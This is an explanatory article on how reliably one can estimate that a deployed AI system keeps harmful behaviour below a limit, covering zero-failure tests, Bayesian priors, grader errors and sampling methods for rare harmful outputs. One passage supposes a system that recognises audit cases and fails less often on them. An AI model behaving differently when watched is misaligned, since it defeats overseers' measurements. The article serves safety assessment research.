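# How reliable are estimated probabilities that a deployed AI system stays within safe bounds?

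## What the estimated probability refers to

A safety probability is an estimate of how likely a deployed AI system is to keep some harmful behaviour below a set limit until someone next examines it. Similar estimates were made for other kinds of software first. In the early 1990s, British nuclear experts could not agree that the software protecting the Sizewell B reactor would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and the regulators eventually accepted the plant on a claim of one in 1,000 (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*). Software engineers define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large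 Language Models*, apply this definition to language models, replacing the period of time with a number of future tasks.

### The parts of the claim

The claim that a system "stays within safe bounds with probability P" has a definite meaning only if it specifies the behaviour, the bound, the conditions of use, the period and the evidence. These details are necessary because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes, no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

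People who count different things will report different rates for the same system, so a written rule is needed for what counts as a use and what counts as a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support chatbot for billing disputes. One use is a whole conversation, and a failure is a conversation that gives materially wrong advice, discloses private account data or falsely reports that the dispute is over. A grader, either a person or a model, applies the rule to each output and sometimes makes mistakes. The choice of rule can also determine the conclusion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives,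 and the developer used the same data to reply that it met a different standard of fairness.

The safe bound is a stated limit on the measured behaviour, for instance at most one harmful output in 100,000 conversations. Because it limits a frequency, a list of known faults is not enough to determine whether a system meets it. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many as removing a hundred of these rarer faults.

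A system's failure rate also depends on its operational distribution, which is the mix of inputs and situations encountered in use. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) writes the overall failure rate as a weighted sum, Σ q_c p_c, where q_c is the share of uses in context c and p_c is the failure rate in that context. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations about medicines and once in a million other conversations. If 1% of conversations concern medicines, the overall rate is about 2 in a million, well within a bound of 10 in a million. If 20% do, the rate is about 21 in a million, which exceeds the bound.

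The estimated probability covers the period until the next audit, which is a dated, deliberate examination rather than continuous monitoring. The evidence is specific to one configuration of the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that it stays valid only while the operating conditions remain materially unchanged. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists model updates, new tools, expanded credentials and weakened controls as changes that can void or narrow a claim.

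### Three quantities behind one percentage

Suppose someone describes a system as "99.9% safe", and the system will hold a million conversations before the next audit. The figure could refer to:

- the failure rate, p, which is the probability that one use produces the behaviour. A rate of 0.1% means about a thousand failures in the period.
- the probability of at least one failure in n uses, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this at 0.1% over a million uses requires a failure rate of about one in a billion.
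- the probability that the failure rate lies below a limit L, written P(p ≤ L). With L at one in 100,000, the claim can be true of a system that produces ten failures in the period.

The required failure rate differs by a factor of a million between the first two readings. Formal safety guarantees usually take the form of the last one. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues write it as P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the limit on the error and δ is the remaining doubt. They note that this is weaker than a guarantee of no failures.

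Suppose a system has a failure rate of one in a million and is used a million times, with each use independent. The expected number of failures is 1. The probability of no failure is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 1/e, which is 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure, including a 26% chance of two or more. The system's failure rate is still only a tenth of a bound of one in 100,000. A system can therefore meet the bound and still produce a single harmful output before the next audit, and a period without failures does not show that the rate is zero.

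The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent. If one corrupted document in a chatbot's database spoils a hundred conversations at a time, the expected number of failures in a period can still be one, but only about 1% of such periods will contain any failures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume independence for tasks that each start in a fresh session, and they state that the assumption does not hold for agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools.

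### The next audit and the months before it

Failure rates drift, which here means that they change over time, whether because of the system, its provider, its users or its surroundings. For example, a system with a bound of 10 in a million on its failure rate might be audited on 1 January and 30 June. Its rate starts at 2 in a million, rises to 30 after an update at the start of March, and falls to 3 after a repair at the start of May. The system is within its bound at both audits, although it spent two months at three times that bound. With steady traffic, even its average rate over the half-year, about 12 in a million, exceeds the bound.

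The probability that the rate is within the bound at the next audit is at least as high as the probability that it stays within the bound the whole time until then, and may be much higher. Estimating the second probability requires calculating over the rate's whole path, not only its value at the audit.

### Chance variation and ignorance of the rate

The 63% in the earlier example reflects only chance, because the failure rate was exactly one in a million and only the timing of failures was uncertain. In practice nobody knows the rate exactly. Bishop and colleagues call chance variation in the world aleatory uncertainty and the assessor's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty about the rate, but the chance variation would remain even if the assessor knew the rate exactly.

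A forecast has to average over both the possible failure rates and the chance of failure at each rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is one in ten million uses and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000. Over a million independent uses, the probability of at least one failure is 0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 99.995%, or about 19%. Using only the most likely rate gives 9.5%, about half the correct figure, while using the average rate, about 1.1 in a million, gives 66%, which is far too high.

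Statistical confidence is easily mistaken for the probability that the system is safe. In Zhao's customer-support example, the limit is a failure rate of 2.5%, the estimate is 1.8% and the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%. Although the estimate is below the limit, the evidence does not support accepting the system, because it is also compatible with a failure rate above the limit. The 95% is a property of the method, which produces a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated applications. Calculating the probability that this particular system is safe also requires an assumption, made before the test, about how good such systems are likely to be.

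That prior view matters a lot in certification. Suppose that under the test deVadoss describes, a system at or over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. If 90 of 100 candidate systems are over the limit, up to four or five of them will pass on average. If six of the ten good systems also pass, then up to about four in ten of the certified systems are over the limit, even though the test worked as designed.

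### Calibration, overconfidence and conservatism

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies later observed. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain it with a model that reads eye scans. Among the images to which the model gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should show disease. Their example concerns a model's predictions about its inputs, but the same test applies when an assessor estimates the probability that a system stays within its bounds. Among systems given a 99% chance of staying within bounds, about 99 in 100 should do so.

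An overconfident estimate gives a breach too low a probability, or comes with too narrow an uncertainty range. A conservative estimate errs, if at all, towards overstating the risk. The Sizewell case shows what a conservative claim requires. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that experts who were reasonably confident of a failure rate better than one in 10,000 could claim only one in 1,000 and treat that figure as true. Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is below y, and claims nothing more. In the worst case the rate is y if the assessor is right and 1 if the assessor is wrong, so the probability of failure on the next demand is x + y − xy. To defend one in 1,000, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000. The doubt x affects the result as much as the limit y does, and is usually much larger.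 The required confidence falls quickly once the system has operated successfully for some time.

A figure that is suitably cautious about the next demand can be badly wrong about a longer period. Bishop and colleagues warn against raising it to a power to forecast survival over many demands. With the numbers just given, doing so yields a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is a 90% chance. Calling an estimate "conservative" also doesn't make up for thin evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that the method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow.

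One system staying safe cannot confirm a stated 99.9% probability of safety. That outcome has a probability of 0.999 if the forecast is right and 0.9 if the true figure is 90%, so it favours 99.9% over 90% by a factor of only 1.11. A breach would favour 90% by a factor of 100. Checking such high probabilities takes many forecasts, because even if the true figure were 99%, 300 independent forecasts would have a 5% chance of containing no breach. Ruling out true figures below 99.9% at the same standard takes about 3,000 independent outcomes without a breach. Forecasts about products built on the same underlying model share errors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

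deVadoss proposes a way to get more observations out of a single deployment. An auditor secretly selects cases from real traffic and scores the evaluator's stated failure rate r against the outcomes by squared error. The expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest when r equals the true rate p. This is a sound check on an estimated rate, if the sample is large enough to contain some failures. It does not check the probability that the rate will remain below a limit next quarter, and deVadoss's numerical evidence is all synthetic.

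### From test data to the coming months

Estimating a probability for the next few months from a set of tests takes up to five steps: counting failures, extrapolating to rarer ones, transferring the result to real use, projecting it forward and updating it through monitoring. A confidence bound computed from the count alone covers only random sampling error. Zhao stresses that more observations do not correct an unrepresentative mix of inputs, a biased grader or a false assumption of independence.

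Failures are miscounted when the grader misses them or flags harmless outputs, and when related cases are counted as independent. Records may also lack detail, leaving assessors unsure which types of failure have occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative confidence bounds for this situation.

When the bound is too low to test directly, analysts must extrapolate. One approach uses elicitation probabilities, which measure how often a fixed query produces the behaviour in question when sampled repeatedly. An analyst can use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among millions of queries. The error comes from the assumed shape of the extreme tail, where the test has little or no data.

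Transfer means adjusting test results to the operational distribution. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does this by weighting each class of test case by its modelled frequency in use. Those frequencies may be wrong, and reweighting cannot supply results for situations that nobody tested, so *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) limits its statistical certificate to inputs inside the certified domain. Differences within a class also matter. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the prompt format without changing the meaning moved one language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A system may also recognise that it is being tested. In deVadoss's model, if it recognises half the audit cases and fails 80% less often on those, a true failure rate of 2% is measured as 1.2%.

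Projecting forward requires uncertainty propagation, which means calculating how uncertainty about inputs or the present state becomes uncertainty about a result or a future state. The simplest projection holds the rate constant and so ignores drift. A less crude one may use linearisation, which replaces a curved relation with its tangent at the best estimate so that simple algebra gives the variance of the result. If the relation bends sharply near the bound, the resulting range can be too narrow or in the wrong place.

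Monitoring can correct the forecast after release if the observations are good enough. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports without a record of how much people used the system give a count of incidents but not a rate. Vadlamani and colleagues add that the true outcome may arrive late or not at all. Repeated certification decisions introduce another error. If a system exactly at its limit can re-enter certification after every withdrawal, and has a 5% chance of passing each fresh test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

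## What tests without failures can show

Safety-critical software typically has to pass a fixed number of randomly chosen tests without failure before anyone relies on it. Passing every test is the best result that testing can produce, and it allows an auditor to conclude that the failure rate is probably below a limit that depends on the number of tests.

### The upper limit on the failure rate

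Suppose a system has a failure rate p, and an auditor runs n independent tests that are representative of its operational distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n.

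| Tests without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate may well be zero, but it may also be as high as 0.1%. To support a bound of one harmful output in 100,000 conversations, an auditor needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, unless they extrapolate from fewer. A 99.9% chance of no failure in a million uses requires a failure rate of about one in a billion, and so about 3 billion tests without a failure.

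Requiring zero failures also means rejecting many good systems. A system with a failure rate of three in a million is well within a bound of ten in a million, yet it has only a 41% chance of passing 300,000 tests without a failure. The auditor can instead allow one failure, which raises the required number of tests to about 474,000 and this system's chance of passing to 58%. The auditor must decide this before testing, because relaxing the zero-failure rule after seeing a failure gives bad systems a second chance, and more than 5% of systems at the limit will then pass.

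### The chance that the next uses are clean

An upper limit on the failure rate is not a forecast. To calculate the probability that the next m uses will be clean, the assessor needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely each failure rate was before the tests. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem weights each rate p in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ with these weights gives

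P(next m uses are clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n tests without a failure, the chance that the next n uses will also be clean is just over one half. After 3,000 clean tests, there is only about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 uses will be clean, and a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. After a given number of hours without failure, there is a 50:50 chance that the software will run for the same number of hours again without failing.

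The uniform prior gives only a one in 100,000 chance that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, and few people would be so pessimistic about a system from a competent developer. Littlewood and Strigini concede that their flat prior is "rather unrealistic". In their more general formula, the chance that a long run without failures will continue for as long again is about (1/2)ᵃ, where a smaller a represents more prior belief in very low rates. With a = 0.5 the chance is 71%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior (a = 1).

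The more favourable prior reduces the required testing by only about half. To be 99% sure of a million clean uses, an assessor needs about 99 million clean tests with the uniform prior and about 49 million with the more favourable one. Only a much stronger prior belief would reduce the number to a practical level.

### The 1993 arguments against relying on tests

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about requirements like the one that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But an assessor with no prior belief about the system would need to see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of operation without failure to have even odds that the next billion would also be free of failures.

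NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few for a reliable decision. A test with a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and at most a 1% chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

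Both papers consider whether developers could show sooner that a program meets the target by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times that average. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

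Another possibility is redundancy, since a vote among separately written versions of a program could be far more reliable than any one version if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programming teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely.

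Testing is more practical for systems that testers can run much faster than users do. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could reach their target for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. Chatbots have a similar advantage, because testers can run many simulated conversations at once. A test of 300,000 conversations is feasible, although one of 3 billion is probably not. Driverless cars lack this advantage on real roads, where the same calculation shows that testers would need to drive an enormous number of miles.

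In a retrospective article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheaper computing had made very long tests possible. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They said the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Once long tests are practical, confidence depends more on whether the test equipment and the grader are trustworthy.

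### Design evidence as prior belief

The natural reply to the 1993 arguments is that assessors never rely on tests alone. They also know how the developers built the system, how similar products have performed and what formal analysis has shown. A Bayesian calculation can include all of this as prior belief.

Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but they calculate how strong the belief would have to be. In one of their examples, the software is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it is tested for 1,000 hours. An assessor who considers the requirement met after a test without failures must have believed beforehand that the software had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised this to 50%. Almost all of the final confidence came from the prior belief, so it is only as justified as the reasons for that belief.

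Littlewood and Strigini found that a development method's past success gives only modest grounds for confidence in a new product. If the method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the assessor had no opinion of the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of a product that misses its target. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. Mathematical proofs can provide stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its environment, which may differ from the real ones.

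### How a small doubt can dominate the estimate

Design evidence therefore leaves some doubt, and even a small doubt can determine the result. Strigini (2025) illustrates this in workshop slides titled *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to

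0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is 10,000 times the maximum risk that certification was supposed to guarantee, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% of models that are worse than claimed. The arithmetic is the same for an assessor who is 90% confident that a single system's failure rate is 10⁻⁷ and thinks it is otherwise 10⁻².

Strigini suggests that assessors also gather evidence for a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. Tightening this fallback claim from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ lowers the risk from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Regulators already welcome such evidence, although they would not need it if they were certain of the main claim.

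Clean operation also lowers the estimated risk, by an amount that depends on how unsafe the worse models are. If they have an accident probability of 10⁻², then 1,000 clean flights make it very unlikely that this is one of them, and the risk falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If they instead have a probability of 10⁻⁵, the initial risk is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the claimed figure, and 1,000 clean flights hardly change it, because even a bad model would very probably complete them without an accident. A moderately unsafe system can therefore pass tests that would quickly expose a grossly unsafe one.

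### Conservative Bayesian inference

In practice an assessor may be able to say "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below this figure" but have no basis for saying how bad the rate would be otherwise. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, deals with this in four steps:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, for example 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000.
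2. The method considers every prior distribution that is consistent with those beliefs.
3. It updates each of them on the test results using Bayes' theorem.
4. It reports the result that is least favourable to the safety claim.

The least favourable prior gives an answer at least as bad as any other distribution consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs would give. Nobody has to believe the prior for this to hold.

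Before any tests, the worst case, as in the Sizewell calculation, is that the 1% doubt falls on a system that always fails, which makes the probability of failure on the next use about 1%. Fifty clean tests rule out such a system, so the new worst case places the 1% on a failure rate of about one in 50. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the tests, and a much lower one would add less to the probability of failure on the next use. That probability falls to 0.057%, slightly above the one in 2,000 (0.05%) that the assessor started with.

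The worst-case probability of failure on the next use never falls below one in 2,000, however many clean tests follow. The assessor did not specify how the probability is distributed below that figure, so the method places all of it at one in 2,000. Bishop and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for most experts, and propose letting the assessor also state a probability that the software has no faults. Suppose this probability is 50%, with the 1% doubt unchanged. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case probability of failure on the next use is about 27 in a million, compared with 500 in a million without the additional belief. Most of this improvement comes from the belief that the software has no faults, which a single failure would disprove. That belief is easier to defend for simple, formally verified software than for a large language model.

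*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* extends the method to the probability that the next m uses are all clean, including cases where some tests have failed. The paper compares the method with a uniform prior for a claim of 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will be clean. With the uniform prior, the claim needs 4,602 clean tests. The conservative method uses only the total probabilities that the same prior gives to very low, low and higher failure rates, and it needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean tests. These numbers are high partly because the uniform prior gives so little weight to low rates, so an assessor with good design evidence would need fewer tests. The comparison still shows that a calculation that appears neutral can depend heavily on the detailed shape of the prior, for which the assessor may have no evidence.

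If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 with the uniform prior and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative method. Developers who have just repaired a fault may want to restart the count from zero. The paper cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that keeping the failure on record and assuming the repair made no difference is more cautious. If the failure stays on record, a failure on the 100th test leaves more than 9,000 tests still to run with the uniform prior, about twice as many as starting again would require.

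The assessor's beliefs may also be too vague for the method to use. If the assessor states only a single confidence figure and one test fails, the worst-case probability that the system will run without failure in future is zero, however many other tests have passed. The stated justification is that such an assessor has given no reason to rule out a system that nearly always fails.

### Correlated tests

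All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Suppose an auditor writes 100 scenarios and produces 30 variants of each, making 3,000 tests. If the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, there are only 100 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, not 0.1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens when an assessor suspects that the tests are correlated. Their model has two parameters, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. When λ equals x, the tests are independent. When λ equals 1, the first outcome repeats indefinitely, so a system passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x. A system with a failure rate slightly above one in 10,000 then has about a 99.99% chance of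 passing every test, and tests after the first add no evidence.

They then consider three assessors who are between 60% and 83% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and who think there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. At first, tests without failures increase the assessors' worst-case confidence almost as quickly as they would if the assessors were certain the tests were independent. With more such tests, the confidence peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

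A long run of tests without failures can reduce confidence in a system, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the tests are independent and the failure rate is one in a million. The assessor gives the other 5% to the possibility that the failure rate is unacceptable and the tests cannot reveal it. A good system would occasionally fail in a very long series of tests, but ineffective tests never produce a failure, so each test without a failure makes it more likely that the tests are ineffective. The assessor's confidence in the system falls from 95% to 87% after a million tests without a failure, and to 11% after five million.

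The decline towards zero occurs in the worst case, after a very large number of tests, for an assessor who assigns zero probability to the system being free of faults. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results in which the conservative and conventional estimates stay much closer together when the assessor allows for that possibility. They also find that suspecting negative correlation, where failures tend to be spread out, makes no noticeable difference if no test fails.

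A follow-up paper by Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, reports that in some scenarios a test with a few failures supports more confidence than a test with none. A likely reason is that an isolated failure among many successes is evidence that the outcomes don't just repeat one another. According to the paper, testing is also futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system, because favourable results will eventually lower that confidence further. The practical lesson for an auditor is to check that the tests are varied and can detect failures before adding more.

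### Errors by the grader

The calculations also assume that the grader is always right. Let s be the share of true failures that the grader catches, and f the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that the grader flags as failures. If the true failure rate is p, the grader will report

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term is the failures caught, and the second is the false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 100,000, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. In a million outputs, the grader catches 9 of the 10 failures and also flags about 1,000 harmless outputs. The observed failure rate is about 0.1%, or 100 times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in 100 is a real failure.

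In principle, an auditor who knows s and f can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

p = (observed rate − f)/(s − f)

When failures are rare, however, the correction requires a very accurate value of f. In this example, a 1% error in f (0.00101 instead of 0.00100) changes the estimate of p by about one in 100,000, which is as large as the true rate. To measure f that precisely, the auditor would need to run the grader on about 40 million outputs already known to be harmless.

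False alarms also make a test with no flagged outputs unlikely. Even a grader that wrongly flags only one in 100,000 safe outputs has a 95% chance of flagging at least one output in 300,000 tests of a flawless system. The usual solution is for people to check every flagged output. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, they would have about 300 outputs to review, which is manageable.

Missed failures make the system look safer than it is, and they are harder to deal with than false alarms because nobody reviews the outputs that the grader passes. Suppose the grader catches a share s of failures, raises no false alarms and flags nothing in n tests. The 95% upper limit of about 3/n then applies to s·p, the rate of caught failures, so the limit on the failure rate p is about 3/(s·n). After 3,000 tests with no flags, the limit is 0.1% if the grader catches every failure and 0.2% if it catches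 half. If the grader never recognises a particular kind of failure, the tests set no upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

Checking a random sample of the passed outputs will reveal few of the missed failures if they are rare. Auditors can instead give the grader known failures and count how many it catches. The 3/n rule applies here too, so a grader that catches all 60 known failures could still miss about 5% of failures. That figure holds only for failures similar to the examples, and real failures may be harder to recognise than ones an auditor has already identified.

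## Experiments that extrapolate from small tests to rare harmful outputs

Supporting a bound of one harmful output in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, if each test counts only as a pass or a fail. Researchers have tried to reduce this number by getting more information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times out of 10,000, and a single test of that request would almost certainly pass. By sending the same request many times, testers can estimate the request's elicitation probability, which is how often it produces a harmful answer. Two requests that both pass a single test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

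The failure rate is the average elicitation probability across the operational distribution. Measuring these probabilities in a small test does not by itself remove the limit set by the 3/n rule. If an auditor measures 1,000 queries and finds that each has an elicitation probability below one in a million, about 0.3% of queries in real use could still be of a kind that the test missed and that always produces the harmful output. To claim a lower failure rate, the auditor has to make an assumption about the most dangerous queries that the test did not contain.

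### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The researchers first collected one "greedy" answer to each request, generated by always picking the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random and had a grader model score them for harmfulness.

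| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. For many requests, harmful answers were very rare. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers took few samples, but to more requests when they took 1,000.

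False alarms by the grader could have inflated these shares, but the result for Olmo-3-7B suggests they were rare. Even if every flag on that model's answers was false, the grader wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000, which is enough to affect 18% of requests. False alarms cannot explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B unless the grader was much less accurate on that model's answers.

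### Importance sampling

Direct sampling requires many samples when harmful answers are rare. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples will contain none. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples leave a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the modification. If x₁ to x_k are the sampled answers, the estimate is

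elicitation probability ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and modified models, respectively, give exactly that answer. Suppose the modified model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

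The correction is right on average as long as the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. The estimate is more precise when the two models' harmful answers are similar. The researchers therefore adjusted the original model's internal activity so that it refused less often, and searched for the version that gave the most stable estimates.

On the 313 requests, the method's results generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and it used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two other behaviours, flattering the user and inventing facts, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rare.

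This agreement is weaker evidence for the rarest outputs. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, and at an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the direct estimate depends on about one harmful answer. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by direct sampling. If the modified model seldom produces some type of harmful answer that the original gives, most estimates will be too low and a few will be much too high.

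The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which an outside auditor may not have. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need to build a modified one. They periodically shift their sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the behaviour.

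### How much the wording matters

An elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's elicitation probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful of the 25 alternatives.

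Direct sampling on 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, confirmed the effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of requests produced at least one harmful answer with the original wording, and 61% did with the worst alternative. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%.

These figures compare an original request with the worst of 25 versions, so they overstate the effect of a typical rewording. Some rewordings also softened the request, so part of the difference may come from a change in meaning. In one published example, the user no longer admits to wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund.

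Since small changes in wording matter so much, an assessor needs estimates for a whole population of queries. Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ as

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of test queries at or below the threshold. If 1% of test queries exceed it, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including one that does. The formula matched the results well when they estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and applied it to the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split leaves versions of nearly every request in both groups. The formula also cannot extrapolate. If no test query exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the estimated chance is zero, however many queries the system will receive.

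### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to extrapolate beyond the highest elicitation probability in the test. Most of the team worked at the AI developer Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
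3. Estimate the survival S for each of the ten highest scores, which is the share of all queries that score higher. For the i-th highest score, this is about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert it back into a probability.

The score spreads out very small probabilities. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has −1.93, and one half has 0.37. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending the line can't produce an impossible value.

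The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many kinds of data, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, log S becomes nearly linear at high values. Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove that log S is already close to linear at the test sizes they use.

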